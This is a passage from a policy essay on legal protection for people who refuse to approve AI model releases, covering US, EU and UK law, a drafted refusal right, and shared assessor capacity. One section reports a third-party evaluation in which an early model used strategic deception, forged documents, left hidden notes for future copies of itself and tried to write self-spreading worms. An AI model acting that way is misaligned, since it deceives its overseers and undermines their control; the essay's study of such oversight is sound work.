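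AB 1405 may protect some refusals indirectly. It requires audit reports to describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess. If a partner deleted the paragraph about the shortened tests and told the evaluator to sign, the report would violate AB 1405, so section 1102.5(c) should protect the evaluator if she refused. The violation would be easier to prove than a danger from the model, because the court could compare the draft with the final report. The protection would apply only to audits that AB 1405 covers, and licensed accountants could argue that they had followed their own profession's reporting rules instead.

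In July 2025 a coalition that included the trade association TechNet argued that the whistleblower clause was unnecessary because section 1102.5 and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protected employees who report wrongdoing, according to a California Senate committee's analysis. The coalition was partly right, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Sarbanes-Oxley protects the employees of private contractors who report fraud at a listed company. But the act mainly concerns fraud, so a report about shortened tests would usually qualify only if the company had misled investors about them. The coalition also wrote only about people who report, so its argument is no reason to think that existing law protects those who refuse.

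### The Right to Warn letter and the federal bill

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, set up anonymous channels for concerns, support open criticism, and not punish employees who go public after other channels fail. They didn't ask for a right to decline work. Many of the laws that followed also lack this right, though SB 53 added rules that employees could refuse to help break.

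The letter helped lead to the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, support the bill because it would protect reports about a substantial and specific danger even if the company had broken no law. They imagine a company that finds a model capable of devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to evade, and publicly misrepresents its test results. When they wrote, an employee fired for telling the government about this would probably have had no legal recourse. SB 53 has since improved the position of such employees in California.

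The bill would cover independent contractors and former employees, and it isn't limited to frontier developers. It would protect reports made to government officials or within the company, but probably not to journalists. It would not protect refusal itself. If Congress passed it, the evaluator could safely tell the government about the shortened tests, but her manager could still fire her for refusing to approve the model.

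The bill doesn't appear to have become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a supporter would have to reintroduce it.

### Europe and the UK

The EU gives outside assessors much better protection when they report. Since 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to violations of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the most serious risks. If the evaluator worked in Paris and had reasonable grounds to believe the shortened tests broke this rule, she could report it inside the company or to the authorities. The EU's AI Office has run an online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

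The directive covers employees, self-employed people, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. Retaliation includes cancelling a contract for services, and the protection extends to the firm a whistleblower works for. If an assessor at an outside firm reported a developer and the developer then dropped the firm, the firm could have a claim. Few US laws offer similar protection. However, people rely on the directive through national laws, so procedures and compensation vary by country.

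The directive protects people who report but gives no general right to refuse. Article 14 of the AI Act does not fill this gap, although it concerns people who can stop an AI system. Companies that sell high-risk systems must design them so that a human overseer can decide not to use the system, override its output, or halt it with a stop button or something similar. The business using the system must also give the overseer the necessary training and authority.

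Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, and an employee stops it because it has begun to reject everyone from one neighbourhood. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that she be able to stop the system, but it doesn't forbid the bank to discipline her for doing so. For that protection, she would need national employment law. Article 14 also wouldn't help an evaluator who objects to the release of a general-purpose model, because it covers only high-risk systems. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

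UK law protects workers, including agency workers and some contractors, who disclose information in the public interest. This includes information about a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger doesn't involve a breach of the law. A contract can't remove this protection.

Protection for refusing is narrower, though it extends further than the American workplace rule. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect herself "or other persons" from a danger she reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal heard the case of a chef who had refused to cook food he considered unfit to eat, and ruled that "other persons" can include the public. The evaluator could argue that a release tomorrow creates an imminent danger, but the company would reply that any attack might be months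 or years away.

British courts also separate a report from the conduct around it. Gulf International Bank dismissed its head of financial audit, Linda Kong, after she raised concerns about a loan agreement and questioned a colleague's legal knowledge. In 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the bank dismissed her for how she treated her colleague, not for what she disclosed. Her whistleblowing claim therefore failed, although she won an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal. An employer could use the same reasoning against an evaluator who both reports and refuses. The evaluator's best hope might then be an ordinary claim, because a tribunal could find it unreasonable to dismiss someone for declining to approve an unfinished test.

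### The engineer who sued xAI

A lawsuit against xAI may soon test how well California law protects people who raise AI safety concerns. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County in June 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026).

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and became one of its leaders within months. He alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected Kim's proposals for safety measures on the chatbot Grok. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports these claims and notes that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning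 Grok Safety* (Bloomberg, 2026) also reports Kim's claim that Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on safety to company leaders. Kim now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. These are allegations, and a court may find that xAI had other reasons for firing him.

According to the complaint, xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". That wording probably reflects the law in force when Kim lost his job. SB 53 took effect more than three months later, so Kim can't easily rely on its protection for reports of catastrophic danger. Under section 1102.5, an employee must link a safety concern to a violation of law, which is awkward for someone who mainly feared that the company would release something dangerous.

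Kim says he complained repeatedly, but the reports don't mention him refusing to approve a release. If he wins, the case would help people who raise concerns inside a company, but it might do little for an evaluator who refuses to approve a release. The case is still worth watching because few AI safety employees have taken such a dispute to court, and the judge may have to decide how closely a warning about a model must relate to a particular law.

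### Contracts, shares and visas

Confidentiality terms are one reason an assessor with a good legal claim may decide not to use it. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or else lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who later spoke out, had about $1.7 million in shares at stake, according to Gantt. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. As Bullock and Arnold point out, that promise didn't stop other companies from writing similar terms, and a person may stay silent even if a court would not enforce the agreement.

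Several laws now limit such terms. California bars employers from adopting rules that prevent employees from reporting violations to the government or to certain people inside the company (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). SB 53 also bars frontier developers from signing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. A 2016 federal law gives people, including contractors, immunity from trade secret claims if they tell a government official in confidence about a suspected violation of law. This immunity is valuable to outside assessors, who often have no other protection, but it doesn't cover dangers that break no law or stop the developer from ending their access.

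An employee who signs an arbitration clause agrees to take future claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually with no jury and little chance of appeal, and the public may never learn what happened. Federal law overrides most state attempts to ban these clauses. There is an exception for sexual harassment, which a federal appeals court applied in November 2026 to eight former SpaceX employees who say the company fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged posts. Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration* reported that they may sue in court, and Holland (2026), in *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX’s arbitration clauses*, noted that the judges split two to one. An evaluator whose complaint is only about a model's safety has no such exception. She may win in arbitration, but the result would do little to clarify the next evaluator's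 rights.

Shares can matter more than salary. AI companies often pay employees partly in shares that they receive over several years, and someone who loses her job usually forfeits the rest. Suppose the evaluator has $600,000 in shares still to come and thinks that refusing carries a 30% chance of dismissal. On average, refusing costs her

0.30 × $600,000 = $180,000.

If the law would restore the shares in 40% of such dismissals, the cost falls to

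0.30 × 0.60 × $600,000 = $108,000,

before she pays a lawyer or waits years for a decision. Even a fairly good legal remedy leaves her with more than half of the original risk.

For an employee on a work visa, time is the biggest problem. Someone in the US on an H-1B visa, which depends on a sponsoring employer, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Kim's lawsuit began about nine months after xAI dismissed him. A visa holder in his position might have had to leave long before her case started. She could pursue it from abroad, but a court order reinstating her would do little good if she couldn't legally return to work. Temporary relief of the kind SB 53 allows would help her more than a large award three years later, if a judge acted within weeks.

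Before refusing, an evaluator should therefore find out which state's law applies, whether she signed an arbitration clause, when her next shares vest and when her visa would run out. If she has reasonable cause to think the company is breaking the law, she should usually report it in writing to a recipient specified in the law before she refuses. The table shows what protection, if any, she would have under each law in the case of the shortened tests.

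| Law | Does it protect her refusal? | Does it protect her report? | Are outside assessors covered? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety law, section 11(c) | No, as the task doesn't physically endanger her | Only about dangers at work | Yes, as employees facing physical danger | Danger to the public |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Only if approving the model would actually break the law | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe the law was broken | Only against their own employer | Reasonable mistakes by people who refuse |
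| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes, if she reasonably believes the release is illegal or a specific danger to the public | Yes, on the same grounds | Individual contractors, yes; firms that lose a client, no | Evaluators who work in other states |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, if she is a covered employee | No | Refusals and contractors |
| Illinois audit law, as amended in May 2026 | No | Yes, but she can't sue under it | No | A remedy for retaliation |
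| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes, if she believes in good faith that approving would break the law | Yes | Mostly no | Refusals over dangers that break no law |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Not directly | Only about her own audit firm's violations | Employees of registered auditors | Reports about the developer |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | No | It would, even if no law was broken | Independent contractors, yes | Refusals, and it isn't law |
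| EU Whistleblower Directive | No | Yes, with reasonable grounds to believe the AI Act was broken | Yes, including their firms | Refusals |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No; it requires a means of stopping high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | No | No | Retaliation, and general-purpose models |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Only if she reasonably believes the danger is serious and imminent | Yes, if she reasonably believes it is in the public interest | Agency workers and some contractors | Dangers that develop slowly |

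## Drafting and running a refusal right for AI work

The evaluator whose manager cut ten days of tests to four would have a good claim in New York, an uncertain one in California and a weak one in many other places. A legislature could give assessors like her a clear right in about a page. A developer could put most of the same terms into its employment contracts without waiting for a law.

The most useful starting point is a guide to laws that protect AI whistleblowers, by Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*. Koch runs a nonprofit that helps people inside AI companies raise concerns, so the guide is partly advocacy. Most of it covers reporting, but its rules on proof and pay suit refusals too. These eleven clauses combine those rules with a quick procedure for settling disputes:

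1. Anyone who assesses an AI system for a large frontier developer may decline an assessment task or withhold a sign-off on the grounds in clause 2. The right extends to employees, contractors and the staff of outside firms, and to any other employee whom the developer asks to approve a release.
2. The assessor must reasonably believe that going ahead would break a law or the developer's published safety framework, that the developer has cut short an agreed test or withheld evidence she needs, or that the release would create a substantial danger of death, serious injury or comparable harm to anyone.
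3. A belief is reasonable if someone with similar expertise and the same information could hold it, even if it proves wrong.
4. She gives her manager and the developer's head of safety a one-page written notice of her ground, her evidence and what would change her mind.
5. Within five working days, a qualified reviewer who doesn't answer to the release team gives a written second opinion.
6. The release waits for that opinion, unless it is an urgent fix to a system already in use. If the reviewer agrees with the assessor, the release waits until the developer fixes the problem or its chief executive overrules them both in writing, with a copy to the regulator.
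7. Nobody may sign in her place, or decide on the release, without first reading her notice. The developer may not avoid this rule by dropping the signature or renaming the release. "Release" includes a model's first use inside the company for anything except testing.
8. The developer keeps the notice, the opinion and the decision for ten years, and tells the regulator each year how many refusals it received and how each one ended.
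9. Nobody may punish her for refusing. A court presumes retaliation if the employer acts against her within 90 days or at her next pay review, unless the employer proves otherwise by clear and convincing evidence.
10. If she wins, she gets her job back, double her lost pay including shares, and her legal costs. A judge may order her temporary return to work while the case continues.
11. She loses this protection if she didn't believe what she wrote in her notice. An honest mistake is not bad faith.

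### Which refusals to protect

Clause 1 has to cover people whose job is to object. Lawyers call warnings that employees give as part of their normal work "duty speech", and US states don't consistently protect it. An employer can argue that a red-teamer who reported a danger was just doing her job and so was not a whistleblower. Ganz and Koch want the law to rule out this argument. A refusal right needs the same rule, because withholding a signature is also part of an assessor's normal work.

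They also want protection for outside assessors, their staff, job applicants, and anyone an employer wrongly suspects of being a whistleblower. Protecting the last group matters for refusals because a manager may remove an assessor as soon as he suspects she won't sign.

The harder choice is how far clause 2 should go. Ganz and Koch would protect only someone who refuses an order that requires breaking a law, rule or regulation. A year earlier, both had contributed to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), which would also protect someone who declines a task she reasonably believes "poses a significant risk to public welfare".

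There is a good case for the narrower version. A judge can read a statute, but few methods for assessing AI are settled enough for a judge to decide whether a model is dangerous. A mistaken refusal can also hold up a product, whereas a mistaken report leads to an inquiry. The evidence for reporting is better too. Ganz and Koch cite research crediting whistleblowers with uncovering 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits, but they give no such figure for refusals.

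Hardly any law forbids the release of a dangerous model. Suppose the evaluator completes all ten days of tests and finds that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer's framework sets no threshold for that ability, the release may break no rule, in which case she has no ground to refuse under the narrow right. For nurses in Texas, by contrast, possible harm to a patient is enough to start the state's safe harbor procedure, according to the Texas Board of Nursing's *SHNPR Resource*.

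On balance, the wider right is worth having, but only if each refusal gets a quick second opinion, which limits the harm from a mistaken refusal. A legislature that won't go that far should at least protect refusals over shortened tests and withheld evidence, because a tribunal can check those grounds against documents.

### From notice to decision

Under the draft, the evaluator's refusal might go like this.

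| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday | She sends her notice. It states that the developer stopped the tests after four days and that she will sign when someone finishes them or shows her why four days were enough |
| Monday | The developer pauses the release and saves the exact model, its logs and the test plan |
| Tuesday | The next available reviewer on a list agreed in advance gets the same access as the evaluator |
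| Wednesday to Friday | The reviewer reads the logs, repeats the most important tests and questions both sides |
| Following Monday | The reviewer agrees, disagrees, or reports that the evidence doesn't settle the question |
| Afterwards | The developer finishes the tests, gets its chief executive to overrule both assessors, or releases without her signature if the reviewer disagreed with her |

An auditor or assessor who refuses work should stay on full pay throughout the refusal. Ontario's labour ministry considers a worker to be still at work, and entitled to her wages, during her employer's first investigation of her refusal (Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Part V*).

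The procedure needs a rule for an inconclusive review. If the reviewer can't decide because the developer withheld evidence, the pause should run for another five days, so that the developer gains nothing by withholding it. If she can't decide because the science is unsettled, the release should go ahead with her opinion and the evaluator's notice attached. Otherwise an evaluator could block any model by asking a question nobody can answer.

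The reviewer's five-day deadline is short by the standards of whistleblowing law. The EU directive gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond to it, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. The reviewer can meet the five-day deadline only if the developer and its assessors have agreed on a list of reviewers, and given them security clearance, before any dispute starts.

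Under this draft, an assessor acting alone can delay a release for five working days, or ten if the developer withholds evidence. To delay it longer, she needs the reviewer's agreement, and the chief executive can still overrule both of them. These limits address critics' worry that such a right gives one person a veto.

That last power need not be a fatal weakness, because the chief executive has to sign a document that describes the danger and send it to the regulator. Lawyers for anyone the model later harms would ask for a copy, so many executives would rather finish the tests. Once the regulator has enough experts of its own, the legislature could give it the final decision instead.

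### What a negative opinion does without legal force

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company.

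Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, a document describing its tests and risks, and called the increase in deception over an earlier model "highly concerning". It also had a plausible explanation: most of the tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and the early version was far too willing to obey harmful instructions. Anthropic had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this. It corrected this and other causes before releasing the final model.

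However, Anthropic had no results from Apollo Research for the final version. It relied on its own tests of similar situations, which suggested the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter quoted in the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* liked the system card overall but thought it strange that Anthropic hadn't brought Apollo Research back.

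Anthropic may well have been right about the final model. Apollo Research had objected to an earlier version, so releasing the later one didn't directly contradict its advice. The public learned of Apollo Research's warning only because Anthropic chose to publish it, and the advice didn't entitle Apollo Research to check whether the correction had worked. Under the draft, Anthropic would have had to show a reviewer that it had fixed the problem, and the obvious way would have been to repeat the tests. If it skipped them, its chief executive would have had to explain why in writing.

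### False alarms and delay

Assessors will often be wrong, even if they are good at their work. Suppose that 5 of 100 releases are unsafe, and that assessors object to 80% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the rest:

0.80 × 5 + 0.10 × 95 = 4 + 9.5 = 13.5.

The assessors object 13 or 14 times, and 4 of those objections, about 30%, are right. If only one release in 100 were unsafe, about 7% of the same assessors' objections would be right. A tribunal therefore shouldn't infer incompetence or bad faith from a run of failed objections.

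If every objection pauses a release for five working days, the 100 releases are delayed by a total of 67.5 days, or about two-thirds of a day each. Safe releases account for 47.5 of those days, which is about 12 days of needless delay for each unsafe release that assessors flag. If each day of delay costs $5 million, that comes to about $59 million. This is a low price for catching a model that could help start a pandemic but a high one for catching a model that sometimes gives bad tax advice, which is why the danger ground in clause 2 covers only serious harm.

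The second opinion removes many of the mistakes. If the reviewer upholds 90% of the sound objections and 20% of the mistaken ones, then

0.90 × 4 + 0.20 × 9.5 = 3.6 + 1.9 = 5.5

objections stand, and about 65% of them are right. If the developer fixes every problem that the reviewer confirms, 1.4 unsafe releases still reach the public, compared with 5 if nobody could object.

The number of work refusals upheld depends heavily on who judges them. Ontario's labour ministry received 266 notices of work refusals from March to May 2020 and by June had upheld only one related to COVID-19, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met*. Quebec accepted 22, although Ontario produced more than three-quarters of the two provinces' pandemic complaints about unsafe work (Global News, 2020). Ontario's workplaces can't have been that much safer, so the inspectors were probably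 applying different tests. Employers had also settled many disputes before an inspector ruled. Reviewers of AI work refusals should publish the standard they use and explain each decision, or the outcome will depend on which reviewer handles the case.

A developer worried about losing ground to rivals can avoid most of the delay by asking for the sign-off a week before the planned release, so that any review finishes in time. A law would also impose the same pause on every large developer it covers. A foreign rival might still gain a few days, which is a real disadvantage but usually a small one for a product the developer expects to sell for months.

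### When somebody else signs

Replacing an assessor is sometimes legitimate, since she may be ill or plainly wrong. It becomes dangerous when the replacement signs without knowing why the first assessor refused, or when the decision-maker never hears of the refusal, as happened before the Challenger launch.

Some Canadian provinces require employers to warn a replacement worker in writing. In Alberta, the employer must tell the replacement that someone refused the work, why they refused, and why the employer thinks the work is safe, according to HR Insider's *OHS Work Refusal Reassignment Requirements*. British Columbia also requires written notice if the employer reassigns the work before resolving the dispute. For AI work, the employer's explanation is the most useful part, because a manager who has to justify in writing why four days of tests are as good as ten may find that he has no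 good reason.

In Ontario, a worker who replaces someone who refused work has the same right to refuse. An AI law should follow this rule but limit repeated pauses. If the second assessor refuses for the same reason, the developer should go to the original reviewer instead of starting another five-day pause.

Developers can avoid the signature in ways that factories can't. They could remove the signature requirement from the release checklist, call the release a "research preview", or have an AI agent approve it. Clause 7 prohibits the first two. A drafter should add that an AI system can't serve as the replacement signatory, although it could help the reviewer check the logs.

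A good record also makes the dispute easier to settle later. When a Texas nurse objects orally, her supervisor's written record must include a description of how they worked together on the problem (*2025 Texas Statutes* (2025)). For an AI release, the manager could write his reply on the same page as the assessor's notice. The reviewer would then see both arguments as they stood before anyone knew how the release turned out.

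The yearly count in clause 8 would fill a gap, since hardly any regulator can tell how often people refuse. Ganz and Koch want authorities to publish anonymous figures on whistleblowers' cases, their outcomes and how long they took. Authorities should publish the same figures for refusals and leave out assessors' names, or developers could use them as a list of people not to hire.

### Pay, shares and visas

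Ganz and Koch recommend the rule California already uses for reports under SB 53, which puts most of the burden of proof on the company. They would add a presumption, taken from California's SB 497, that any punishment within 90 days is retaliation.

The presumption would help the evaluator if the company fired her the next week. But a manager could avoid it by waiting until day 91, or by giving her a poor raise at the end of the year. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using official channels. Clause 9 therefore extends the presumption to the next pay review. An employee who expects to lose her job might object to a release just to gain this protection, but the company could still rebut the presumption with records of her poor work from before the refusal.

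Equity makes up much of what she stands to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, 44–57% of it in equity. If an engineer with that pay spent two years fighting her dismissal, the award would depend greatly on what the law counts as pay.

| Two years' back pay | If equity is 44% of pay | If equity is 57% of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $624,000 | $479,000 |
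| Cash and equity | $1,114,000 | $1,114,000 |
| Cash only, doubled | $1,248,000 | $958,000 |
| Cash and equity, doubled | $2,228,000 | $2,228,000 |

Leaving out equity would cost her between $490,000 and $635,000. Courts would probably include it in many cases, but Ganz and Koch want the law to include it explicitly. They also want back pay doubled, as it is for some people who report financial fraud. Doubling only the cash would roughly make up for the missing shares, leaving little or nothing to compensate her for two years of stress and uncertainty.

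The table assumes that the shares keep their value. If the company's value triples during the case, the shares would be worth much more to her than their price on the day she lost her job, so the law should let her choose which to receive. Average figures also understate the risk for people whose savings are mostly in one company. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, the shares he put at risk were about 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

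For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, even the largest award in the table is only about 0.04% of that revenue. Ganz and Koch therefore propose fines set as a share of revenue, and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate. The fines make sense, but criminal penalties seem too harsh for most disputes over a refusal, because a manager may honestly believe the assessor was wrong. They would suit a manager who destroyed the assessor's notice or lied to the reviewer.

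Money that arrives late may not help much. Wilson and colleagues note that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, and that three more years passed before he gave evidence. They propose letting an employee go to federal court if the government hasn't decided her case within 180 days. Ganz and Koch want judges to be able to grant temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal.

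One proposal would give an employee on a work visa temporary permission to stay in the US if there is reasonable cause to believe that the wrongdoing she disclosed took place. Only the federal government can grant this permission. A state could instead let a judge order the company to keep employing her until the case ends, which should usually preserve her visa as well as her salary.

### Refusals in bad faith

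An assessor might use a refusal right to settle a score, win a promotion or delay a company she wants to see fail. Ontario's labour board heard a similar case, in which an employee shut down a production line, supposedly because two colleagues were fighting. The board decided that this was not a proper work refusal (Dentons' *Employee Stopped Production Line "To Be Difficult", Not Due To Safety Issue* (2016)).

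However, people should not be punished for their motives. Ganz and Koch would protect reports whatever the motive, because employers often use an employee's grudges to defeat a valid claim. An assessor who dislikes her manager may still be right about the model. It would be better to ask whether she believed her notice. Hiding test results that contradict it, or offering to sign in exchange for a raise, would be strong evidence that she didn't.

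Political refusals are harder to judge because the belief is usually sincere. Suppose an assessor thinks nobody should build more powerful AI and objects to every release. Clause 4 requires her to write down what would change her mind. If she names a test or a safeguard, the reviewer can consider it. If nothing would change her mind, she objects to the company's whole business and should ask for different work.

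The penalty for refusing in bad faith should be modest. The assessor would lose her protection for that refusal, and a certifying body could review her certificate. She shouldn't owe the developer for the delay, because the threat of a $25 million bill for five lost days would silence honest assessors too. The law should penalise managers who mislead the reviewer at least as heavily, since they have more to gain.

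### A version for outside firms

An outside firm rarely needs to refuse all work, because it can put its objection in the report. Financial auditors have standard forms for this, and AI auditors could adopt them.

| What the firm finds | What it does | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence except on one important point | Gives a qualified opinion that names the exception | Everyone who receives the report |
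| A serious danger or serious non-compliance | Gives an adverse opinion | The regulator, on the same day as the client |
| Too little evidence for any conclusion | Declines to give an opinion and lists the missing evidence | The regulator, on the same day as the client |
| Pressure to change its findings, or a client that misrepresents them | Withdraws and gives its reasons | The regulator within five working days, and any successor |

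Withdrawal should be the last resort, since it removes the people who know most about the problem. The right to use any of the four responses has to be in the contract before the work starts, and no confidentiality clause should apply to the notice to the regulator. Each assessor also needs a right of refusal that she can use against her own employer. Otherwise, a partner could change her adverse opinion to a qualified one to keep the client.

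The employee's remedies don't fit a firm, which has no job to return to. Ganz and Koch suggest protecting "persons" instead of "individuals", a legal term that can include organisations. The law could then require a developer that drops a firm after an unfavourable opinion to pay it two years' fees. In the earlier example of an auditor with five years of work worth $500,000, a refusal raised the chance of losing it from 5% to 60% and cost her $275,000 on average. With $200,000 in compensation after a refusal, the cost would be

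0.60 × $300,000 − 0.05 × $500,000 = $155,000.

That is a big improvement, but she would still lose money by being honest. Even with compensation, the refusal right protects a firm only during a contract. It doesn't stop developers from avoiding firms with a reputation for refusing. Developers could often identify these firms from their public adverse opinions, and a firm would struggle to prove why it lost a bid. A pool that assigns auditors is the only reliable way to prevent this.

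### Objecting to a lawful use

Some AI workers want to refuse work that is legal and does exactly what the customer wants. In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal. DeepMind staff in London then sought union recognition, asking for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

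Google rejected the request by DeepMind's UK staff for union recognition and offered talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). In October, research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). On 12 November, two unions asked a UK government body to trigger a ballot covering about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

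Staff were still preparing to vote on 1 December. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that management argues staff may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which projects they work on. UK law partly supports this argument, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. Winning the ballot might therefore not give staff the right to refuse.

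This kind of refusal is conscientious objection, and it needs a separate procedure. A safety reviewer can check whether a model misidentifies targets, but not whether a colleague's opposition to war is correct. If moral objections could pause a release, every assessor would get a say over the company's contracts, and managers would find it easier to dismiss real safety warnings as political.

A simple conscience clause would let an employee ask in writing to stay off a defined kind of project, such as weapons or surveillance. The company would move her to comparable work at the same pay if it reasonably could. Her objection wouldn't delay any release, and she wouldn't have to prove that she was right. British law has let medical staff decline to take part in abortions since 1967, except where a woman's life or health is in grave danger. An AI company could make a similar exception by requiring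 an objector to keep monitoring a live system until someone takes over.

The usual objection is that a whole team might refuse and leave the company unable to perform a lawful contract. That is possible in a small specialist group, and the words "if it reasonably could" give the company a defence. But without a conscience clause, the company may lose the staff who object. Liguori told Steinhorn that she could no longer find the motivation to stay. She also published a DeepMind employment contract that barred staff for life from sharing negative opinions about the company, which is now looking to change that term.

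Some objections can fall under both procedures. Part of Liguori's concern was that the contracts didn't require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. An assessor who shares that concern might find that operators have two seconds to review each target when the developer's safety plan assumed thirty. She could refuse to sign off for that reason, and the release would wait for a second opinion. If the developer restored the thirty seconds and she still wanted no part in choosing targets, she would use the conscience clause, and somebody else could sign.

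## Building a corps of assessors in lower-resource countries

A quick second opinion on a refusal requires a second qualified assessor, and many countries have hardly any. Their regulators also can't pay what AI companies pay. These countries must decide which work their own people have to do, which they can share with neighbours, and which they can rely on people abroad to do. Regulators of medicines, aviation, engineering and cybersecurity have faced the same choice, with mixed results.

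### Borrowing another regulator's findings

Medicines regulators often use a trusted foreign regulator's findings instead of repeating its work, a practice called reliance. To show which regulators deserve trust, the World Health Organization (WHO) grades them from level 1 to level 4, where level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system. In WHO's African region, seven regulators were at level 3 in 2025, up from two in 2018, according to WHO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025), but 37 of the 47 were still at level 1. Mozambique became the tenth African country at level 3 in August 2026, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). That count includes Egypt, which WHO places in another region. WHO also lists regulators that meet its highest standards, and the list covered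 39 agencies as reported in WHO (2025).

Reliance saves a lot of work. If a drug factory already holds a valid certificate from a strict regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration, two East African inspectors can review its documents within 14 days instead of travelling to the site.

East African regulators also review new medicines jointly. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time for a joint review fell from 553 days to 259. But each country still has to approve a recommended medicine before it can be sold there. *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* reports that the region reviewed about 202 products in roughly ten years and recommended 107, and that national authorities then took far longer than their 116-day target to approve them. A country that relies on shared AI assessments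 should therefore set itself a deadline to accept each finding or explain in writing why it won't.

A foreign finding also can't replace local checks. In WHO surveys in 2019 and 2020, laboratories fully tested 437 samples of antibiotics and malaria drugs from the region and found problems in 190 (43%). Those samples may not be typical, but they show why a factory's certificate is not enough. Similarly, a health ministry can't learn from a foreign laboratory's report on an AI model whether a local clinic's chatbot built on that model gives safe advice in Hausa.

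Reliance also leaves a country vulnerable to cuts in other organizations' budgets. After the aid cuts of 2025, WHO's department for regulation lost 35 experienced staff, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026).

### Sharing inspectors

Aviation regulators have gone further by sharing staff. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, links fifteen regional safety bodies and programmes. The African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC) also runs a pool of inspectors whom member states lend to one another. The pool began in 2012 and has grown from 50 experts to 150. In 2025 it sent 11 missions to six countries, all paid for by outside partners, according to AFCAC's *Update on the AFI CIS Program* (2025).

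The results vary widely. AFCAC's *Assistance missions to the AFI States under the AFI-CIS framework* (2023) compares how fully countries applied ICAO's safety standards in January 2021 and June 2023. Sierra Leone rose from 18% to 77%, though ICAO had yet to confirm the second figure. AFCAC put the country's score at 73% in 2025. Eswatini stayed at 35%, Lesotho at 21% and the Central African Republic at 8%. These flat scores don't prove that the missions failed, because ICAO had not yet checked progress in some of the countries. But Eswatini's score was still 35% in 2025, after three more missions.

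The average for Africa was 62% in September 2025, against a target of 75%. It was 76% for basic aviation law, 48% for continuing surveillance and only 38% for resolving safety concerns. This makes sense because visiting experts can draft a regulation in two weeks, but someone who lives in the country has to keep inspecting the airline and make it fix what is wrong. A pool of AI assessors would probably have the same weakness.

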